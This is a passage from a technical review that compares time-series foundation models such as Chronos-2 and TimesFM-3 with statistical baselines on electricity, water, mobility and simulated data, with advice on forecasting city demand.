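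The 9% gain without extra inputs may be an underestimate, because Chronos-2 received only two weeks of context while the average used four. On the same feeders, *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* found that Chronos-2, when given one week of context, barely beat a simple rule. Its error fell quickly as the context grew to a month, but hardly at all after that.

Adding weather data can improve forecasts less where solar panels matter less. In Texas, it reduced demand errors by about 5% to 7% for the foundation models and transformers that could use it.

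### Replacing observed weather with forecasts

The heating study reran its Munich forecasts for 208 days between June and December 2024, using temperature predictions from a European weather model. RMSE rose by 10% for Chronos-2 (from 11.4% to 12.6% of mean demand) and by 7% for TabPFN-TS (from 11.9% to 12.8%). A live test might give slightly different results because the weather centre had produced these predictions retrospectively.

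If the same 10% increase in error applied to the full-year comparison, Chronos-2's error in Munich would still be 39% below that of seasonal naive and 33% below that of AutoARIMA. In Flensburg, it would be about 30% and 32% lower, respectively. Imperfect temperature forecasts would therefore remove only a small part of its lead over these baselines.

Kaljevic and colleagues added artificial noise to the future inputs instead. They set its size by fitting an ARIMA to each input and measuring the errors. The table shows how adding the future inputs changed zero-shot Chronos-2's mean absolute error, compared with leaving them out:

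| Future inputs | New England | North American utility | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −46% | −20% | −9% |
| Noise at half the measured size | −39% | −16% | +2% |
| Noise at the measured size | −24% | −10% | +21% |
| Noise at five times the measured size | +143% | +89% | +110% |

In California, Chronos-2 did worse with moderately noisy future inputs than with none. TimesNet was more robust to noise. With noise of the measured size, its error was still 18% lower than without future inputs.

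Besides weather, the New England inputs in this experiment included the grid operator's day-ahead estimate of demand, which is itself a forecast of the target, and the California inputs included future solar and wind generation. The noise was also independent from hour to hour, while a real temperature forecast is often too high or too low for many hours in a row. The heating study is therefore the better guide to how much ordinary weather forecast errors worsen demand forecasts a day ahead.

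Errors in weather forecasts are likely to reduce accuracy more at longer horizons. The four-day forecasts for the German feeders used weather forecasts issued only one to three hours before each target time, even on the fourth day. With a real four-day weather forecast, Chronos-2's gain over the four-week average would probably lie between the 9% it achieved without extra inputs and the 28% with them. It could fall below 9% if the model relied too heavily on a poor forecast.

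### From single feeders to a whole region

A better method can remove a larger share of the error when demand is aggregated. Suppose a simple rule has an avoidable error of 5% of demand at every level of aggregation, for example because it ignores the weather. If random variation adds an error of 20% on a feeder, the combined error is $\sqrt{20^2+5^2}=20.6\%$, and a perfect model would reduce it by only 3%. If random variation is only 1% across a region, the combined error is $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}=5.1\%$, and a perfect model could remove 80% of it.

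Real data follow this pattern only loosely. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* compares Chronos-2 with ten other methods on demand up to four days ahead. Its simple baseline copies the same hour from the last working day, Saturday or Sunday, and counts holidays as Sundays. These are mean absolute errors as a share of average demand:

| Method | Region (Baden-Württemberg) | Feeders | Clients |
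|---|---|---|---|
| Day-type rule | 5.5% | 33.5% | 10.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.9% |
| Best conventional neural network | 2.4% | 20.6% | 8.9% |
| Standard transformer, trained on the data | 2.2% | 19.2% | 8.0% |
| Chronos-2, as released | 2.9% | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| Chronos-2 below the day-type rule | 48% | 42% | 23% |

Chronos-2's gain over the simple rule was largest for the region and almost as large for the feeders. The feeders' gain may be partly because sunshine affects every solar panel on a feeder at once, so weather data can remove the error it causes. The clients had the smallest gain, even though Chronos-2 had trained on earlier data from the same meters. But they are not especially small consumers, since the published errors imply an average demand of several hundred kilowatts per client, against about 17 kilowatts per feeder. The three datasets also differ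 in country and period, so aggregation can't be the only reason for the different gains.

The ranking against trained methods changed more clearly. Chronos-2 came second on the feeders and first on the clients, but eighth of eleven in the region, where its error was 30% higher than the standard transformer's. Its largest errors there came around holidays. Its forecasts were too low after New Year and too high on Good Friday and in the days before Christmas. It also failed to predict the change in demand over the long weekend after Ascension Day.

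Holidays matter more in a regional total because millions of people change their routine at once, and there is little random variation to hide the effect. The trained transformer had learned from data going back to 2015. But Chronos-2's context is shorter than a year, so it didn't include the previous Christmas when the model forecast the days before the next one. Adding markers for school holidays and long weekends reduced Chronos-2's error by only about 3%.

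Chronos-2 did better at short horizons. For the region, it had the lowest error of all methods from two to six hours ahead, and for the feeders it led for the first six hours. The transformer's error grew more slowly, so it overtook Chronos-2 at longer horizons. Average errors also don't show how results differed between series. The transformer was significantly better than Chronos-2 on 46% of the feeders, and Chronos-2 was better on 20%. Among the clients, the transformer was significantly better on 39% and Chronos-2 on only 14%, but Chronos-2 had the lower average error because its largest gains came at meters that were hard to forecast.

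A wider comparison also supports foundation models over conventional machine learning. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) collected 54 energy datasets, including district heating, national demand and power generation. Chronos-2 with covariates had a median normalised error of 0.472, 23% below that of XGBoost and 32% below that of random forest, another tree-based method. They tuned both tree methods for each task, which makes these baselines more demanding than a forecast that repeats yesterday's demand. They also found that accuracy improved with aggregation. However, their median covers much more than city demand.

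### Peaks on low-voltage feeders

Grid companies care most about the hours when a cable might overload. Kaas and colleagues counted a peak whenever average demand over an hour exceeded 40% of the feeder's maximum, and did the same for power flowing back into the grid. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of predicted peaks that occurred with the share of actual peaks that the method predicted, and equals 1 when the predictions are perfect.

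| Method | Demand peaks | Peaks in power fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week average | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Chronos-2 without weather or calendar | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Chronos-2 with both | 0.75 | 0.78 |

The four-week average predicted demand peaks almost as well as Chronos-2, because households tend to use power at similar times each week. Chronos-2 was far better at predicting power fed back into the grid, mainly when its inputs included information about sunshine.

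Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 90% of outcomes at the median feeder, while the simple baseline's covered only 58%, about what one would expect from four weeks of history. When the researchers used the 0.95 quantile to predict demand peaks, Chronos-2 caught 98% of them, but 62% of its alarms were false. The baseline caught 89%, and 51% of its alarms were false. The better choice depends on whether a missed overload costs much more than an unnecessary intervention.

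The feeder data became public after the models were released, which rules out direct leakage. The test period ended in March 2025, before Chronos-2 was released, so indirect leakage remains possible.

### City water demand

Comparable tests of foundation models on city water demand are hard to find. Kreusel and colleagues include water supply among their nine datasets, but their comparison with the historical average covers all nine together.

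*Probabilistic Multi-Step-Ahead Short-Term Water Demand Forecasting with Lasso* (2020) includes suitable baselines for hourly water demand. It compares its own method with seasonal ARIMA models that use periods of 24 and 168 hours, and with simple forecasts such as an average for each type of day. Fitting the established models to up to four years of data took too long for real-time use, so the researchers used a shorter history. A water utility could run the same baselines beside a foundation model on its own data.

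## Results on mixed benchmarks and simulated series

Developers rank foundation models on public benchmarks that mix city data with retail, economic, medical and computing series. These benchmarks are much larger than any single-city study, but only a small part of them resembles an operator's data. Simulated series resemble real city data even less, but researchers know the true process behind each one, and no model can have seen the values before.

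### The standings in autumn 2026

Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026), in *Timestral*, compare the leading models on GIFT-Eval (97 tasks), fev-bench (100) and TIME (98) as of 15 October 2026. Mistral's largest model ranked first on all three. Their comparison contains no statistical methods. In the table below, AutoARIMA's result comes from a July snapshot in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), and the result for SCUM, the combination of four statistical models, comes from Shchur and colleagues. Each figure shows how far the method's error was below seasonal naive's:

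| Method | GIFT-Eval, point | GIFT-Eval, quantiles | fev-bench, point | fev-bench, quantiles | TIME, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral (209 million parameters) | 34.3% | 55.4% | 39.5% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| t0-gamma | 33.9% | 54.8% | 38.0% | 49.4% | 36.3% |
| TimesFM-3 | 33.3% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 30.2% | 51.5% | 35.5% | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 29.5% | 51.0% | 30.2% | 42.2% | 33.1% |
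| SCUM | – | – | 15.7% | 20.2% | – |
| AutoARIMA | – | 8.8% | – | – | – |

TimesFM-3's relative MASE on GIFT-Eval, a geometric mean over the 97 tasks, is 0.667, so its error on a typical task is a third lower than seasonal naive's. If seasonal naive missed by 30 trips an hour, then at their respective ratios TimesFM-3 would miss by 20.0 trips, Timestral by 19.7 and Chronos-2 by 20.9. The leaders therefore differ much less from one another than from seasonal naive.

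Foundation models' lead over good statistical methods is smaller but still substantial. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's point error was 23% below SCUM's, and Timestral's was 28% below it.

AutoARIMA's score on GIFT-Eval looks very poor, partly perhaps because some runs did not finish. *Time Series as Language* (2026) publishes relative errors for each task and replaces missing results with 1.0 when it averages them. AutoARIMA scores exactly 1.000 on three tasks with five-minute computing data, so these runs probably failed and were given seasonal naive's score. But failures cannot explain the whole gap between AutoARIMA and Chronos-2. Even if AutoARIMA had failed on half of all tasks, its gain over seasonal naive on the other half would have been only about 17%, compared with Chronos-2's overall gain of 51.5%. The large gains on quantiles are also partly due to seasonal naive's poor intervals,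 so point errors are a better guide for an operator who needs a single-number forecast.

### How well the averages describe a city

These averages combine all kinds of data, but fev-bench publishes every model's score on every task, so anyone can compute separate averages for mobility and energy. In GIFT-Eval's 2024 transport results, AutoARIMA beat seasonal naive on CRPS but not on percentage error. Those results predate the current foundation models.

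In September 2026, The Forecasting Company's model t0-beta had a lower quantile loss than seasonal naive on all 100 fev-bench tasks, including every mobility and energy task. This is indirect evidence about city data. Some of these scores may come from another model, because fev-bench replaces results affected by training overlap. Seasonal naive is also easy to beat on hourly data, where the benchmark's default season is normally a day.

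The mix of datasets gives mobility little weight:

| Datasets | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 | 26 |
| Mobility | 7 | 7 |
| Cloud computing | 8 | 20 |
| Retail | 4 | 20 |
| Nature, economics and health | 20 | 23 |
| All | 55 | 96 |

A model that had no advantage on the seven mobility tasks in fev-bench but reduced errors by 40% on the other 93 would still score 37.8% overall, the same as TimesFM-3. A model could therefore earn this score without any advantage in forecasting demand for bikes and taxis, though the tests on city data make that unlikely.

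More than half of the datasets in each benchmark contain daily, weekly or less frequent values and so have no 24-hour cycle. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026) notes that on GIFT-Eval the ranking of foundation models against networks trained on each dataset depends strongly on the data frequency, and that some foundation models deteriorate at long horizons. A score dominated by daily sales and monthly economic data is therefore a weak guide to how well a model will forecast the next day's rush-hour demand.

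TIME gives some reason to expect better results on city demand, which is strongly seasonal. It uses 50 datasets from 2020 to 2025, separate from GIFT-Eval's, and also scores models by type of series. Meyer and colleagues, who developed t0-beta, report that all the models they compared did better relative to seasonal naive on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones. But if the seasonal naive forecast repeats the previous day's values on a series with a weekly cycle, part of that gain comes from a poor baseline.

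The overall ranking is also an unreliable way to choose a model for one city. On fev-bench, t0-beta ranked below Chronos-2 but had the lower loss on 43 of the 100 tasks. It also beat TimesFM-3, the leader at the time, on 25 tasks.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, tried to make the choice of model less arbitrary. They took real series from GIFT-Eval and fev-bench and strengthened one feature at a time, such as the trend, a changing seasonal pattern or the influence of a covariate. They measured each model's error and how closely its forecast followed the change. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error for at least five of the eight features in every group of tests. On real series with a particular feature, choosing a model by its results for that feature worked better than choosing the overall leader. An operator can achieve the same purpose more directly with a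 small backtest on its own stations.

### Two earlier studies that favoured simple methods

*Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, which Toner and colleagues published in February 2025, found that seasonal naive forecast demand for cloud computing more accurately than the foundation models did, the opposite of the leaderboard results. Some of the models also produced erratic forecasts. Cloud demand resembles city demand in that people's routines drive both and both have sudden peaks. But the study tested early models, such as VisionTS, which reuses an image network pretrained on photographs. It predates Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TimesFM-3 and Timestral.

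Newer models have done better, though not on every task. On hourly data from the data-centre company Bitbrains in *Time Series as Language*, VisionTS had a percentage error 16% above seasonal naive's, which agrees with Toner and colleagues' finding. Chronos-2's error was 33% below seasonal naive's and AutoARIMA's was 14% below. The original Chronos was already 30% below, so not all early models failed. On the longest task with five-minute data, repeating the latest value reduced the percentage error by 72%, while Chronos-2 reduced it by 42%. Percentage errors favour forecasts that are too low, so these figures are only a rough guide. T0-beta's lower quantile loss on every fev-bench task is stronger evidence of progress, since a fifth of the benchmark's datasets come from cloud computing.

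In the other contrary study, *A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (2025), Olivares and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had understated the accuracy of statistical models. They found that well-run statistical models and combinations of them were more accurate than foundation models. Most of the foundation models they tested were standard neural networks they had pretrained themselves. This avoids leakage, but the results are weak evidence about the best released models. Their data were recorded at daily to yearly intervals, so the statistical methods didn't have to handle a daily and a weekly cycle at once.

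On monthly data, newer foundation models have roughly caught up with statistical combinations. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the official 18-month test period for 1,000 long series from the M4 forecasting competition of 2018. The score below combines two error measures and equals 1 for a seasonally adjusted last-value forecast:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in the 2018 competition) | 0.831 |
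| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and AutoARIMA | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 |

On the M4 data, Chronos-2 was less than 1% better than the average of three statistical models, whereas it led SCUM by 23% on fev-bench. FFORMA, which weights statistical models by the features of each series, outperformed every foundation model. The M4 data have been public for years, so leakage could only have helped the foundation models.

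Both results can be right because the benchmarks differ. Long monthly series with one 12-month cycle suit the usual statistical models. Many fev-bench tasks have hourly or more frequent data, several cycles or useful covariates, but SCUM could use only one cycle, a short history and no covariates. City demand is closer to these tasks, which favours foundation models over SCUM. For the same reason, much of their lead could disappear against a statistical model built for two cycles.

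### Nine simulated processes

*Foundation or Formula?* compares TimesFM-3 with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series. Ebrahim and colleagues used nine processes:

- three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, one of them with a steady drift
- a seasonal ARIMA process whose yearly pattern gradually changes
- an exponential smoothing process with a trend and a yearly pattern
- a level that jumps once
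- growth that levels off
- sparse demand in which about 70% of the values are zero
- an autoregressive process with calm and volatile periods

The simulations used histories of 24, 48, 96 and 200 values for each process, making 36 scenarios with 200 series each. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The seasonal processes had a 12-step cycle, like monthly data. The classical methods were given the correct period, while TimesFM-3 received only the past values.

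TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than AutoARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly less accurate in nine. In the other 16, the test found no clear difference, but it would usually have missed differences below about 6%. AutoARIMA was by far the strongest classical method. Against the other four (seasonal naive, Theta, exponential smoothing and an average of three models), TimesFM-3 won 102 comparisons and lost ten.

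The methods differed more in how badly they could fail. The next table divides each method's MASE by that of the best method in the same scenario:

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst, excluding seasonal series with two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three models | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
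| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times the best method's, which is valuable to someone who forecasts hundreds of series and can't check each one. Other foundation models had worse maximums, at 2.18 times the best method's error for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-2 won ten comparisons with AutoARIMA and lost ten. TimesFM-3's current licence doesn't allow a private bike-sharing company to use it, so Chronos-2's weaker results are more relevant to such a company.

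AutoARIMA's worst ratio also depends on whether seasonal naive is given the correct period. It was 2.22 when seasonal naive had that period. In another version of the experiment, with random parameters, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, and the worst ratios were 1.58 for AutoARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. AutoARIMA's ratio fell because seasonal naive became less accurate, while AutoARIMA itself did not improve in its worst scenario.

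### Four seasonal cycles or two

On the seasonal ARIMA process, the result depended on how many cycles the history contained. These are the average MASE values:

| Length of history | AutoARIMA | TimesFM-3 | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 values (2 cycles) | 2.284 | 1.321 | 1.029 |
| 48 values (4 cycles) | 1.014 | 1.295 | 1.021 |
| 96 values (8 cycles) | 0.886 | 1.124 | 1.005 |
| 200 values (almost 17 cycles) | 0.886 | 1.161 | 1.053 |

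With four or more cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21–24% below TimesFM-3's. With two cycles, AutoARIMA never selected a seasonal model, and its error was more than twice that of seasonal naive. On the exponential smoothing process, AutoARIMA's advantage with four or more cycles was only 4–12%.

Seasonal naive beat TimesFM-3 at every length in the table. This process especially favours seasonal naive because changes in the yearly pattern are permanent, so last year's values are the best guide to this year's. Weekly bike demand usually varies around a more stable pattern, so averaging several weeks helps.

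When Ebrahim and colleagues added the month to TimesFM-3's inputs as a pair of sine and cosine waves to represent the seasonal cycle, its error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios. By contrast, calendar inputs helped in Kreusel and colleagues' tests on real hourly data, but mainly on holidays, which the simulated series don't have.

The R version of AutoARIMA also failed with two cycles, with a MASE of 2.87, so the choice of software doesn't explain the failure. StatsForecast and R differ greatly only for exponential smoothing on histories of 96 values. Using R's result for that scenario would lower exponential smoothing's worst ratio in the last column of the earlier table from 2.72 to 2.13.

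### Sparse demand and longer horizons

When demand is sparse, forecasts near zero score well on absolute error. On such series, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.683 to 0.780, depending on the length of the history, compared with 0.924 to 0.996 for AutoARIMA and 0.668 to 0.718 for always forecasting zero. An operator who followed TimesFM-3's median forecast at a station with sparse demand would keep running out of bikes.

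TimesFM-3's quantiles were more useful, but a very simple method matched them. Ebrahim and colleagues used the quantiles of all past values as the forecast and got a quantile loss of 0.282 to 0.314, slightly lower than TimesFM-3's 0.288 to 0.325. Demand in this simulation is independent from one period to the next, so a better model has no pattern to find. At a real bike station, the chance of a departure depends on the hour. The equivalent baseline there would use past values from the same hour and type of day, and a foundation model would have more opportunity to beat it.

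Ebrahim and colleagues also generated new series for forecasts up to 48 steps ahead. Leaving out the process that levels off, these were the worst ratios to the best method:

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario at 25–48 steps, but AutoARIMA had become the safer choice.

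The foundation models failed much more badly on the process that levels off. When they were given 200 past values, the series had already settled near a level of 200 before the forecast began. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 146 for Chronos-2, 128 for TimesFM-3 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. MASE over the whole horizon was 5.30, 8.37 and 12.22 respectively, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive. Nobody has established why the models predicted a decline. A young bike scheme that has stopped growing could have a similar history, so its planners should compare any long-range forecast with the recent level.

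### From monthly steps to hourly demand

Unlike the nine simulated processes, hourly city demand has a daily cycle inside a weekly one, responds to weather and holidays, and moves together with demand at nearby stations. The simulated series have no covariates and at most one cycle, which lasts 12 steps. AutoARIMA beats TimesFM-3 by 21–24% on simulated data with this cycle, but that is no evidence that it would do so on bike trips.

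The lesson about history length carries over better because its cause is clear. The 20 days of Shanghai bike data contain fewer than three weekly cycles, so copying last week or running a foundation model would be safer there than fitting an automatic weekly ARIMA. With a year of data, the operator has 52 weekly cycles, so this problem disappears.

Horizons also need to be converted, by counting cycles. Twelve steps are one full cycle in the simulation, so the nearest equivalent for hourly demand is one day ahead for the daily pattern or one week ahead for the weekly pattern. Steps 25–48 cover the third and fourth cycles, which are the third and fourth days ahead when counted in daily cycles. A city's overall level rarely changes as much in a few days as it does in a simulation built to show years of growth, so the tests on real electricity and pedestrian data are much better evidence for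 that range.

The simulations were a poor guide even to real monthly data. For each M4 series, Ebrahim and colleagues took the ten simulated series most similar to it in features such as trend and seasonality, and used them to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with AutoARIMA. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06. On the M4 series, the two methods did not differ significantly in a test with up to three forecast origins per series. If results don't transfer between simulated and real monthly data, they are unlikely to transfer in detail to hourly trips.

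A model cannot have memorised newly simulated values, but it may have trained on the same type of series. According to Petralia and colleagues, a fifth of the training mix for the first TimesFM was artificial, including ARMA processes (ARIMA without differencing), seasonal patterns, trends and steps. Timestral was pretrained entirely on artificial series before a shorter stage that included real data. A model may therefore forecast a textbook process well because it trained on similar ones, which would help less with an irregular local event.

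### Simple trends and cycles

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, from October 2026, Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues test more basic abilities with a suite called *SimpleTimeBench*. It contains 28 kinds of artificial series, including straight lines, exponential growth, regular waves and pure noise. Each model receives 208 values and forecasts the next 48. The test covers Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, but not TimesFM-3 or Timestral.

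Chronos-2 extended straight lines almost perfectly, with an error 1% of that from forecasting the historical mean. It was less accurate on exponential growth, where the actual steps were on average 1.9 times as large as the predicted ones, but its error was still 63% below that of the last-value forecast. City demand rarely grows exponentially within a few days, so this weakness matters mainly for longer forecasts of new services, such as the first months of a charging network.

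A tendency to forecast too close to the past average matters more for daily operations. On trends and cycles, an unbiased model's forecasts would fall between the past mean and the actual value about half the time. Chronos-2's forecasts did so 69% of the time, Toto's 66% and Moirai's 80%. If the same happened with bike trips, forecasts would tend to be too low at the morning peak and too high at night. An operator can check for this by averaging the signed error separately for each hour of the day.

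In the most striking failure, Chronos-2 made little use of a second series that revealed the next 48 values of a random walk. Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied that series as past data, so the model had to recognise it as a preview, and its error relative to the last-value forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. When they supplied the same kind of information as a covariate with known future values, Chronos-2 used it almost perfectly.

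A test on the Delaware River shows how much this matters with real data. Water levels at an upstream station precede those at a second station, 100 miles away, by about 14 hours. With only the second station's own history, Chronos-2 had a clearly better MASE (7.16) than DLinear (8.82), a linear model with 840 parameters that was trained in a few minutes. Adding the upstream levels reduced the MASE to 6.74 for Chronos-2 and 6.69 for DLinear.
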